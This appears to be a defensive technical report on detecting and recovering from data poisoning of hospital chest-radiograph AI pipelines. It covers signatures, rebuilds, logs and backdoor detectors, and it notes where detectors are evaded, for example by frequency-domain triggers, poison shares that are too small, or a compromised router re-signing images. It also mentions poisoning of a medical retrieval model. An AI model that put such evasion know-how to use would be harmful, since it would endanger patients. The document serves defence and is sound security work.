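Hospitals seem to have made little use of scanner signatures. *CT-GAN* (2019), which demonstrated software that could convincingly add or remove lung cancers in CT scans, recommends these signatures as the best way to detect such tampering, but its researchers had never seen them used in a hospital archive. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review, found that very few imaging devices could sign images. As a workaround, it describes placing a small computer beside the scanner to sign each image before forwarding it to the archive. An intruder would then have to compromise the scanner, the small computer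 or the connection between them.

The certificates that identify signers need renewing because they expire, typically after a few years, and in 2020 there was no accepted standard for doing this automatically across an image archive. The hospital should also specify the hash function, because DICOM (2026) still permits MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft revision by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, would add signature profiles without these older functions but leaves open the question of quantum-resistant signatures.

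An attacker can also delete a signature, so once a scanner signs its images, the pipeline should reject unsigned ones from that scanner. Older images were never signed, and rejecting them all would discard years of data. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which proposes checks for chest radiographs entering a dataset, keeps "unknown" provenance separate from known provenance. The radiograph network could mark the provenance of its older images as "unknown" too.

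### Honest changes that break the match

DICOM (2026) requires de-identification software to delete the scanner's signature because it contains the signer's certificate. The software also replaces identifiers and may cover text in the image, so the new file can't have the same hash as the original. The standard allows the software to verify the old signature and add its own to the new file, but doesn't require it to.

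A hospital should require both, plus a signed statement linking the hash of the original scan to the hash of the research copy. The list of these links has to stay inside the hospital, because otherwise anyone with a patient's original scan could hash it and use the list to find the research copy. Hashing names or patient numbers doesn't hide them, since an attacker can hash likely values and look for a match.

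Ordinary handling also changes files. For example, an archive may replace another clinic's patient number with its own when it imports a scan. DICOM has a field for the date when an archive last "coerced, corrected or converted" an image, as Innolitics documents. Under one optional profile in DICOM (2026), a system that forwards images removes any signatures if permitted format changes may have broken them, then signs the parts it was able to verify. This keeps images usable, but a compromised router could use the same procedure to replace the scanner's signature with its own. The pipeline therefore needs a list of the expected signers for each source.

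One partial solution is to decode the pixels and hash them separately from the header. That hash stays the same if the file is given a new patient number or a different lossless compression, but not if de-identification covers part of the image. The hash should also include any header fields that affect conversion. Otherwise, an intruder could turn a radiograph into its negative by changing the field that controls whether a converter inverts the image, and the pixel hash would not change.

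For other corrections, the person or program making the change can sign a short record of the old hash, the new hash and the reason. Staff then need to investigate only mismatches without such a record.

### Rebuilding on a second machine

Independent rebuilding can show whether a converter produced the right pixels, which signatures can't. The hospital runs the same transformation code on the same raw data on a separately administered machine, then compares the two outputs.

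If malware on the main server altered 250 of the million images during conversion, the second machine would still produce clean versions, and the two Merkle roots would differ. The team would then compare the trees level by level from the roots down, following only the branches that differ. They would find one altered image in 20 steps and all 250 in at most 5,000.

The second machine must be separate, with its own administrators and accounts. It should install its packages itself instead of copying finished software from the main build service. Otherwise, an intruder in the build service could infect both machines. It should read scans from the clinical PACS or write-once storage, because the research archive may already contain altered copies.

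The code also has to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same output. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking model training by repeating parts of it, fixes the random seeds, the data order, the numerical precision and the configuration. Data preparation also needs fixed random seeds, because they determine patients' research numbers, their date shifts and the split between training and test sets. Both machines need exactly the same package versions. The hospital must keep the de-identification seeds secret, since they could help someone reverse the date shifts.

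Labels from a remote language model are harder to reproduce, because the model may answer differently the second time or the provider may update it. The hospital can save the model's answers and have the second machine rebuild the label table from them. This checks the hospital's own code but not the model.

Small rounding differences between processors can also make two untampered images differ by a shade of grey. A check that ignores such differences could miss a faint backdoor trigger. Running the same converter on the same type of processor is safer, if doing so produces identical files.

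Few teams could start doing this right away. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 pipeline steps from public projects, after excluding those that needed outside data or special hardware. Only three completed every run with repeatable results. Four gave different outputs when run twice on the same code and data, and most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or other errors. A hospital controls its own data and code, which helps, but it should expect similar problems on its first attempt.

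A rebuild doesn't reveal malicious code that runs on both machines. If both install the same infected DICOM library, they will produce the same false images. They will also produce the same false labels if a careless reviewer has approved an altered labelling rule. To check the library, the hospital could decode a set of uncompressed images with a different one on the second machine, since the pixel values should still agree. Even then, a rebuild won't reveal that an intruder changed a report before it reached the storage that both machines read.

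## Detecting an intrusion and finding altered records

To catch changes that signatures and rebuilds miss, the hospital has to find signs of the intruder in its computer and account logs, or find the false records in the data.

### Signs of an intruder

A data pipeline is easier to monitor than an office computer because it does the same few things on a schedule. A converter reads scans, writes images and stops. If it opens a command shell, someone should investigate, because converting an image doesn't require one.

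| Sign | Log that shows it | Who could erase the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A parser or package import starts an unexpected program | The machine's own process log, such as the Linux audit log | Anyone with root access to that machine |
| A pipeline machine contacts a new address | Firewall and domain-name logs | A network administrator, but not someone with root access to the pipeline machine alone |
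| A service account logs in outside its schedule or from a new place | The cloud provider's or hospital's login records | A cloud administrator, who can usually stop further logging and delete stored copies |
| A file changes when no pipeline run is under way | The storage access log, compared with the orchestrator's run history | A storage administrator; someone who controls the orchestrator could also invent a run |
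| A machine's log goes silent | The central server that collects the logs | An administrator of that server |

Logs are safest on a separate server with its own administrators. If each machine sends its entries there as they happen, an intruder with root access to one of those machines can stop new entries or send false ones, but can't delete those already sent. Each machine should also send a short message every few minutes, so that staff can tell when it has stopped reporting. Restarts and network faults also interrupt these messages, so staff need a record of planned maintenance to compare with the gaps.

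The most direct sign of poisoning is a change to stored data with no matching pipeline run. Suppose the label extractor runs early on Sunday mornings, but the storage log shows its account overwriting the label table on a Tuesday afternoon. Either an engineer made a repair by hand or somebody has stolen the account's key. The hospital can see the overwrite only if its storage service records changes to individual files.

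Hawkins gives log searches for detecting IBM's test attacks on training platforms. The Amazon SageMaker search looks for an account that lists the models, looks up their details, downloads files and uploads replacements, all from one IP address within 24 hours. The Azure search matches uploads and downloads of stored files with look-ups of models. The MLflow searches need an access log, which the team has to switch on when it starts the server. One of them looks for the name of IBM's attack tool, which a real attacker could easily change.

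The searches found the staged attacks, but Hawkins doesn't report how often they raise false alarms. The SageMaker search might flag a data scientist who updates a model by hand, and it would miss an attacker who downloads a file on Monday and uploads the altered copy on Wednesday. The searches also look for replaced models, so a hospital would have to rewrite the searches to detect changes to its training data.

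Malicious code inside the label extractor is the hardest intrusion to detect. It can change labels during a scheduled run, using the right account and making only the expected write. If the false rule is built into the code, the code needs no outside connection. It may therefore produce none of the five signs, so the hospital also has to check the data.

### Comparing records with their source

The best check is to compare the research data with the systems that produced them. In the radiograph network, these source systems are the clinical PACS and the radiologists' reporting system. The team can first count the studies from each scanner on each day in the research data and the source systems, which would reveal dropped records. A list of known outages helps separate ordinary gaps from suspicious ones.

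The team can then compare the text of the reports, but it first has to run a clean copy of the de-identification program on the originals because de-identification changes the text. Next, it can run a clean copy of the label extractor and compare the resulting labels with the label table. It can check the images by comparing hashes and by rebuilding them independently.

A computer can compare all 600,000 reports in the research copy with those in the reporting system, rather than just a sample. If an intruder changed 250 reports, the comparison would find all 250. It would also find legitimate differences, because radiologists sometimes add to a report after the research copy is made. The reporting system should have an author and a time for each addition, so staff can concentrate on differences without one.

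This check fails if the intruder has altered the source too, or if the source was wrong from the start, as with a false reading from a compromised patient monitor. It also can't help with labels that experts drew by hand on a single annotation server, or with a dataset from another organisation that won't share its originals.

### Label rates by site, scanner and patient group

Changed labels can shift the share of images with a given finding. Suppose a rare finding normally appears in 1,000 of the network's million radiographs, and an intruder relabels 250 of them as normal. If the count varied only by chance, its standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) would be about 32, so a fall to 750 would stand out. Pneumonia might appear in 100,000 images, with a standard deviation of 300, so a fall of 250 would look like ordinary variation.

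Comparing label rates within subgroups helps if the changes are concentrated in a few of them. The team could divide the million images into 200 groups of 5,000, each with its own combination of clinic, scanner and age band. A group in which 10% of images show pneumonia would have about 500 positive labels, with a standard deviation of 21. Removing 250 of them would halve the rate. If the intruder spread the same 250 changes evenly over all 200 groups, each would lose only one or two labels, too few to distinguish from normal variation.

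This check suits the attack by Kulkarni and colleagues, who hid pneumonia in one age or sex group at a time. Unlike a comparison of error rates, it doesn't require a test set with correct labels, but it does require trustworthy earlier figures showing what is normal for each group.

Dividing the records into smaller groups produces more false alarms. CheXpert labels 14 categories, so 200 groups give 2,800 rates to watch. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, chance alone would set off about eight alarms. Real rates vary more than chance would predict because of flu seasons, new scanners and changes in which patients a clinic sees. An intruder can also keep a rate constant by adding a false positive label for every true positive label removed.

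### How many records to check by hand

If there is no source to compare the records against, someone has to inspect them. If a share *p* of the records is false, a random sample of *n* contains at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 250 altered images in a million, *p* is 0.00025, and a 95% chance of including at least one altered image requires a sample of about 11,982. A radiologist would need about 200 hours to review that sample at a minute per image.

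If all 250 altered records are in one group of 5,000, they make up 5% of it, and checking 59 images from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a reviewer who doesn't know which group to check would need 59 images from each of the 200 groups, or 11,800 in total, so dividing the data saves almost nothing by itself. A lead that points to one group, such as an odd label rate or an unexplained write to one clinic's files, could reduce the work from 200 hours to one.

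The reviewer also has to recognise the false record. If reviewers disagree with 5% of ordinary labels, the 11,982 images would include about 3 altered records and 599 ordinary disagreements. The 59 images from the affected group would include about 3 of each. The 5% rate is an assumption, although Abtahi and colleagues mention disagreement on about 3 to 5% of cases even among expert panels of radiologists.

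A larger sample from a suspect group gives stronger evidence. In 300 images from a clean group, reviewers would dispute about 15 labels. If 5% of the group's labels were false and the reviewers noticed every one, they would dispute about 29. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance, so the hospital could conclude that something was wrong with the group before knowing which records were false.

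Reviewers may miss well-written falsehoods, though. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine searched 200 medical texts for poisoned ones. Their average F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed poisoned texts and false alarms, was 0.49 with 20 poisoned texts in the pool and 0.09 with two. A reader who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two would score 0.09. The study had only two readers, and its texts were for a model to look up while answering, not to train on. But anyone checking clinical notes without the originals would face much the same task.

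### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Statistical detectors examine what a model has learned from each record. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, which its last layer uses to predict the label. A backdoored model has learned to react strongly to the trigger, so images with the trigger may have unusual features for their label, even if a radiologist sees nothing odd.

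Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a model on the suspect data, collect the features of all images with the same label, and find the direction in which those features vary most. Each image's score is the squared distance of its features from the average features along that direction. They remove the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

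The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model trained on data that included 250 poisoned images misclassified about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. It didn't work on the raw pixels, because ordinary pictures vary too much.

The method needs the poisoned and clean images to be far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, σ² a limit on how much the features vary in any direction, and *d* the distance between the average clean image and the average poisoned one. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups if ε is below one half and

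*d*² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If 5% of the class is poisoned, the method is guaranteed to work only when *d*² is at least 120σ². At 0.05%, *d*² has to be at least 12,000σ². The method may still work below these thresholds.

That is a problem for the radiograph network, because an attacker who hides a disease relabels its images as normal, and the normal class is probably large. If the class has 500,000 images, 250 false ones make up 0.05% of it. Abtahi and colleagues list spectral signatures among the primary defences for their scenario of 250 to 300 poisoned images in a million. The experiments by Tran and colleagues offer little support for that choice, because 250 images made up 5% of a class in their tests.

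In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also examine one class at a time. They compress the features to a few dimensions, then use the k-means algorithm to divide the images into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. It is suspicious if one cluster is much smaller than the other, or if the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters separate, is high. The defender can also train a model without one cluster and see whether it gives those images a different label.

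In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the algorithm put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. The method requires no trusted data, but it assumes that less than half of any class is poisoned.

Later attacks evaded both methods:

- In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers told the method which class to examine.
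- *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that features may not separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.
- *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) spread the trigger through an image's fine wave patterns. With 0.4% of the data poisoned, both methods failed. In one test, all ten classes had silhouette scores between 0.31 and 0.34. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which would have flagged every class.
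- *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering sometimes gave clean sets higher silhouette scores than sets with backdoor samples.
- *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) combined several attacks in one dataset. Spectral signatures did better than the other existing defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs.

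The main medical test, in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used 4,708 chest radiographs, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, with a small white square as the trigger. The next table compares the results with those for CIFAR-10. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column is calculated from the class sizes.

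| Data | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest radiographs | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest radiographs | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

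The spectral method did better on radiographs than its falling AUROC suggests. The program ranks each image only within its own class, so the oddest images in a clean class rank as high as poisoned ones. With 28% of the target class poisoned, even perfect separation within that class would give an AUROC of about 0.90.

In the last row, both methods failed although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. The clustering program probably failed because it ignores any cluster with more than 35% of its class. The paper doesn't explain why the spectral method failed. A likely reason is that when half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are about equally far from it. A hospital's data could reach that proportion if an intruder added 1,000 false examples to a finding with 1,000 true ones.

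False alarms were also unpredictable. Clustering flagged nothing in the clean radiographs. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged nothing in three of five training runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. At the rates in those two runs, the hospital would have to investigate about 30,000 to 35,000 clean images in a million.

These results are encouraging for a conspicuous mark on tiny images, but they don't establish that the methods would find a faint trigger in a full-size radiograph, or 250 false labels among half a million normal images.

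### The conformal test

Esfandiari and colleagues compare two models, one trained on clean data and one on the suspect data. Each model produces a set of plausible labels for each image. The test flags an image if its two sets have no label in common.

The sets come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual each label is for a given image. A label's p-value is the share of examples that are at least as unusual, so a low value means the label is unusual for that image. A label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05.

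Suppose a radiograph of pneumonia contains a hidden trigger. The clean model might give "pneumonia" a p-value of 0.60 and "no finding" 0.02, while the suspect model gives them 0.01 and 0.70. The clean model's set then contains only "pneumonia" and the suspect model's set only "no finding", so the test flags the image.

If the two datasets are independent and the order of the records within each carries no information, the test guarantees that the two models' sets of accepted labels will fail to overlap at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of the time, where ε is the threshold. For a threshold of 0.05, that is 9.75%. Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that an effective attack leaves the sets with no overlap, but their definition of "effective" already requires the clean model to reject the attacker's label and the suspect model to accept only that label. The proof doesn't cover a weaker attack that only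 lowers the model's confidence in a pneumonia diagnosis, which could still harm patients.

An attack can poison too little data for the test to detect reliably and still be dangerous. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. With 0.002% poisoned, it missed 48% of triggered images, although the backdoor still worked 69% of the time. On a traffic-sign dataset with 0.01% poisoned, it missed 27.5%, while the backdoor worked 88% of the time.

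The test also did fairly well against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes faint changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. The test missed 9% of cases and had a false alarm rate of 3%. Esfandiari and colleagues didn't use medical data.

The main obstacle is that the test needs clean data. In the patch experiments, the clean set was the original training set before poisoning, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much smaller it could be and still work. A hospital with a complete clean copy could compare the files instead. The test would be more useful for checking new records against an older dataset that the hospital trusts, but new scanners or patients could make the two models disagree even if nobody had tampered with the data.

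### A newer detector

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only 30 verified clean images per class. For each suspect image, the detector finds the mixture of clean images with the same label whose features match it best, then subtracts that mixture. The remainder should include the effect of any trigger. An unusual patient can also leave a large remainder, so the detector looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction. It flags individual images only in classes where this shared shift is far larger than in other classes.

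On three collections of ordinary photographs and up to twelve kinds of attack, SCR found 99.7 to 99.9% of poisoned images on average. It wrongly flagged 0.2 to 2% of clean images, and none when the whole dataset was clean. Each of eight other detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack on every collection. One of these, SPECTRE (a stronger version of spectral signatures), found 86% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on the other two collections, even though the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

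The tests included no medical images, and with its default settings SCR could never flag an image in a model that only separates pneumonia from no pneumonia. SCR compares each class's shift with the median across all classes, and examines a class only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two shifts, so neither can exceed it by more than one typical deviation.

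The poisoned images also made up at least about 9% of the target class in every test. SCR might work well for false images labeled with a rare finding, but it wasn't tested on a share as small as 250 hidden among 500,000 normal images. It also assumes a single target class, and an intruder who controls the label extractor could choose several.

None of these detector tests covered label flipping without a trigger, and no detector can examine a record that the intruder has removed. Detectors are most useful for data from outside the hospital, where staff can't check the source. For its own data, the hospital should compare any flagged image with the original before removing it, because discarding the most unusual images without checking could remove genuine cases of rare disease.

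### Disagreement between models

A hospital can also look for poisoning in a finished model's predictions. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) proposed running many different models on the same patient and showing the doctor all their answers, including the minority ones. They demonstrated this with more than 30 language models on 12 invented cases. Agreement ranged from 48% for a case of dementia with Lewy bodies to 95% for cases of sarcoidosis and Behçet's disease. They aimed to show diagnostic uncertainty, and they describe the system as an illustration rather than a validated clinical tool.

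Abtahi and colleagues (2026) suggest using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. For a radiology model, the hospital would compare the current version with the two before it and with other vendors' products, and measure how often these models normally disagree. If disagreement then rose suddenly, especially in one group of patients, radiologists would investigate.

Comparing a new model's readings with those of older versions could catch an attack that makes it miss pneumonia in patients under 20, provided that the older versions were trained on clean data. The attack causes more disagreements, and so is easier to detect, when the disease is common. Suppose the model reads 500 radiographs a year from the targeted group and normally disagrees with its predecessor on 4% of them, or 20, with a standard deviation of about four. An extra 50 disagreements from missed pneumonias would be obvious, but an extra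 five from missed lung cancers would be hard to distinguish from chance.

MEDLEY is less suited to detecting backdoors, because the models would disagree only when a patient's image contained the trigger, which might happen only once. Abtahi and colleagues want staff to look for patterns rather than investigate every disagreement, which would produce too many alerts. A single triggered case could easily go uninvestigated.

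The proposal fails if all the models learned from the same poisoned data. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs, training methods and data are unlikely to share a weakness. The difference in data matters most, because three kinds of network trained on one false label table will probably all learn the same error. Earlier versions don't help either if the intruder already had access when the hospital trained them.

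If models of different designs agree with each other but differ from older versions, Abtahi and colleagues take this as a sign of a legitimate change, such as new medical practice. This rule could cause a hospital to miss an attack, because newly poisoned data shared by all the current models would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need at least one model trained on data from elsewhere, and a fixed set of images with verified diagnoses on which to compare the models.

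Nobody appears to have tested MEDLEY against poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues label every configuration "unvalidated" and leave the computing power required, the number of alerts and the false alarm rate to future research. MEDLEY is a reasonable idea for an additional check, but a hospital shouldn't count it as a working defence yet.

### Privacy law and checks across hospitals

Some attacks show up only when investigators compare records from several hospitals. In Abtahi and colleagues' scenario of fake patients with scripted histories, each visit looks normal, so the pattern would appear only across many patients' records. Hospitals that train a model jointly without sharing records can also do little to inspect each other's data.

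Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, including HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, make such attacks harder to detect. In their account, an investigator needs a legal basis to compare patients' records, but may be able to get the evidence that would justify the comparison only by making it. They add that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

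Abtahi and colleagues also give the main reply to this argument. They acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the difficulties as practical hurdles that institutions can overcome. A hospital would have to document its monitoring procedure and its reasons, and take legal advice. The argument therefore explains why hospitals hesitate better than it shows that the law forbids detection. The paper offers no case in which privacy law delayed the discovery of poisoning.

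Hospitals can run many of the checks without exchanging patient records. Account and storage logs mostly concern staff and programs, and each hospital can compare its own training data with its own source systems. Hospitals in a joint project could share label counts by scanner and age band, or run the same detector locally and exchange the results. Small counts can still identify a patient with a rare disease, so the hospitals may have to merge small groups before sharing, which would make concentrated changes to a rare finding harder to see.

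## Recovering after a compromise

When a hospital finds malware on a pipeline server, it can usually learn quickly what the malware was and when it arrived. Finding out whether anyone changed the data takes longer, and ordinary security advice rarely covers it. After the April attack on Lightning, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) recommended replacing all exposed credentials, rebuilding affected systems from a clean state and checking the logs, but it didn't mention the datasets those systems had written.

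In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends removing poisoned data and retraining from trusted baselines. The team must first work out which data and baselines it can trust.

### What to do, in order

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Disconnect the server from the network but leave it running, because some malware exists only in memory. Copy the memory, disk, logs, suspect datasets and model files before changing anything. If a language model wrote the labels, save its raw answers too.
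2. **Revoke credentials from a clean machine.** Malware on the affected server could steal the replacements. End open sessions and temporary tokens as well as replacing stored keys. The copies have to come first, because some malware may wipe data when it finds an invalid token.
3. **Fix the earliest and latest possible times of access.** The window opens when any machine could first have run the malware. It closes when the last stolen credential stops working, which may be long after someone deletes the malware and even, as with Trivy, after the team has replaced its credentials.
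4. **List every dataset that the attacker could have written to in that window.** Start from the compromised server and follow the access links outwards to every identity the attacker could have used. Include older datasets that those identities could have overwritten.
5. **List every model trained on those datasets.** This includes models that somebody later fine-tuned from an affected one. The version control and experiment tracking described in *Towards Secure MLOps* record changes to data, code and settings, which makes the search much easier.
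6. **Decide which models to withdraw, restrict or keep in use.** A first decision may be necessary within hours, before the lists are complete.
7. **Rebuild the datasets from raw data.** Use a clean machine and package versions from before the attack.
8. **Retrain and compare.** Train a new model on the rebuilt data and compare its predictions with those of the suspect one.

### A worked case

Suppose the radiograph network's label extractor runs on its own processing server. At 01:50 on a Monday, the server installs a malicious package release, and the nightly job imports it at 02:00. The job writes a new dataset version that night and on the next two nights. The network trains an update to its classifier on Tuesday's version and deploys the update at 07:00 on Wednesday. At 10:00 that day, an engineer reads a warning about the package.

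The server holds only the label extractor's storage key, which can write new label tables and overwrite those from the previous 30 nights. The team disconnects the server at 10:30, makes its copies and revokes the key at 13:00. A thief could still use the key from another computer after the server is disconnected, so the period of possible misuse is about 59 hours, from 01:50 on Monday to 13:00 on Wednesday.

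The team now has 33 suspect label tables and one suspect model. What it can establish next depends on whether the hospital keeps signed manifests and stores the signing key on a separate machine.

| Question | With signed manifests | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the 30 older tables? | Their hashes give the answer in minutes | The storage log may show it, if it records changes to single files; otherwise the team must rebuild all 30 |
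| Are the three new tables correct? | Unknown, because the manifests may certify false labels | Unknown |
| Which models learned from the new tables? | The training record gives the hash of Tuesday's table | The team must rely on job logs and file dates |
| Can last week's model go back into use? | Yes, if the hashes of its data and model file still match | Only if the logs and access list are trustworthy |

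Because of the manifests, the team needs to check only three of the 33 tables. It runs a clean copy of the label extractor on the original reports, as they stood on each night, and compares the results with the three tables row by row.

If Tuesday's rebuilt table matches the stored one, the team still has to confirm that the model trained on that table. An intruder could have changed the labels during training and restored them afterwards. If there is a signed training record, the team can compare the hash of the data the training program loaded with the hash of the rebuilt table. If the hashes match and the training machine never ran the malicious package, the updated model can return to use without retraining. Without that record, retraining is safer.

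Suppose instead that 240 rows differ, and in every one the label has changed from collapsed lung to "no finding". The team has strong evidence of poisoning. It should retrain on the rebuilt data and ask radiologists to reread every image that the updated model handled on Wednesday. The hospital may also have to report the incident.

Two models trained on the same clean data will disagree on some images because training involves chance. The team therefore needs to train several clean models and measure how often they disagree with each other. If the suspect model disagrees with them much more often, particularly on one finding, past patients may have been harmed. A normal rate of disagreement doesn't rule out a backdoor in the suspect model.

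### Withdrawing a clinical model on suspicion

After a compromise, a hospital may know only that someone might have poisoned the updated model. Keeping the model in use could harm patients, but so could removing it, especially if the hospital relies on it to find urgent cases.

A simple calculation helps to structure the decision. Let *B* be the daily benefit of a sound model compared with having no model, *H* the daily harm of a poisoned one on the same scale, and *p* the probability of poisoning. Keeping the model has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, so withdrawal is better when

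*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the classifier only reorders the radiologists' queue, a radiologist still sees every image, so *H* might be about as large as *B*. In that case, the hospital should keep the model unless poisoning is more likely than not. If the classifier clears normal images without a radiologist, a missed cancer could go untreated for a year. If *H* is 19 times *B*, a 5% chance of poisoning would justify withdrawing the model.

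These ratios are invented, and *p* is a matter of judgement. It is probably low after an ordinary credential theft, since none of the package attacks of 2026 is known to have altered training data. An unexplained overwrite of a label table would raise it sharply.

The hospital usually has better options than keeping the compromised model or giving it up entirely. Restoring last week's version loses only the latest improvement, but it requires a trustworthy backup. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (November 2025) called for secure, verifiable backups of models. If no trustworthy version exists, radiologists could act on the suspect model's positive findings but disregard its negative ones. This limits the harm from an attack that makes the model miss disease, but not from one that makes it report disease that isn't there.

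Someone must have the authority to decide quickly. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an AI engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for that action, and the legal team advises. The example has no clinical role because it isn't specific to healthcare. A hospital should add a senior radiologist, who can judge how losing the model would affect patients.

### Why good test accuracy doesn't clear a model

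A good test score is weak evidence that a suspect model is clean, though rerunning the test set is the quickest check. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, compared two image classifiers after an attack that targeted one chosen image, and choosing by test accuracy would have kept the poisoned one. It scored 92.2% on the ordinary test while still giving the attacker's answer every time. The other classifier was free of the attack but scored 91.0%, because the cleaning had also removed many good training images.

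The test set may also have false labels if it passed through the same pipeline. Suppose it contains 20,000 images, including 100 that show a collapsed lung, and the compromised label extractor has marked 40 of those 100 as normal. A model that diagnoses every image correctly would be marked wrong on those 40, while a model that has learned the attacker's mislabeling rule can get a perfect score. Retraining on clean labels would then appear to make the model worse.

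A useful test set needs images that the team has rebuilt from the clinical archive and labels that radiologists assigned by hand, all stored where the pipeline's accounts cannot access them. Even with such a test set, the team will detect broad damage more reliably than it will detect a hidden trigger.

### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to its training data

Sometimes the first sign of poisoning is a strange diagnosis. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that starts from one such error and searches for the training records that caused it. The program estimates how each record affects the model's last layer and uses this to divide the records into two clusters. To remove one cluster's influence, it trains the model to give every label the same probability for those records. If the model still makes the original error with at least as much confidence as before,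 the program rules out that cluster as the cause. It repeats the process on the remaining records until it can rule out no more.

The program took 142.5 minutes on a collection of 1.28 million photographs. It found 99.1% of the poisoned images, and 99.1% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In tests, it also never classified an ordinary error as poisoning, which would matter in a hospital, where most missed diagnoses are not caused by malice.

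The conditions were easier than those in the radiograph network. About 128,000 photographs, a tenth of the total, were poisoned, so the result doesn't establish that the program could find 250 poisoned images. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't reach the rest of the training pipeline, and their method needs tamper-resistant provenance to trace a bad record to its source. Most importantly, it needs a known error to start from, which a hospital that has only found malware on a server doesn't have.

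Li and colleagues also work from a single affected image. They estimate how strongly each training image influenced the model's wrong answer, then relabel the affected image and blur or rotate it. After these changes, the influence of poisoned training images tends to drop sharply, while the influence of clean ones shows no clear pattern. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate below 5% in all six main tests, compared with three for the next-best methods.

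However, the method also flags many clean images. In one test, it flagged about 4,300 of the 50,000 images, including all 125 poisoned ones. The method was unreliable when it started from a known poisoned training image rather than an affected test image. In one of two such tests, the attack still worked every time after retraining, so finding one altered radiograph may not lead the team to the others.

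When hospitals train a model jointly, no one can see all the records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace an error to the participants whose updates caused it. Methods of this kind typically rely on information saved during training (*Beware What You Autocomplete*, 2026), so the hospitals would have to start saving it before anything went wrong.

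### Removing poison without retraining

Retraining can take a lot of computing power, so researchers have developed machine unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of particular records from a finished model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. Even with a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training, none consistently matched retraining.

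The results depended on the attack. In one test, further training on clean data raised a poisoned image classifier's overall accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. This method typically failed against targeted attacks, even when accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned records move the model further than ordinary ones do, and in a direction that clean data barely affect.

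A hospital will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned records, so retraining without the ones it has found can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated records still left the harmful effects in place. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the remaining poison teaches the new model the same trigger. The hospital should therefore rebuild the whole dataset from its originals instead of deleting only the bad records it finds.

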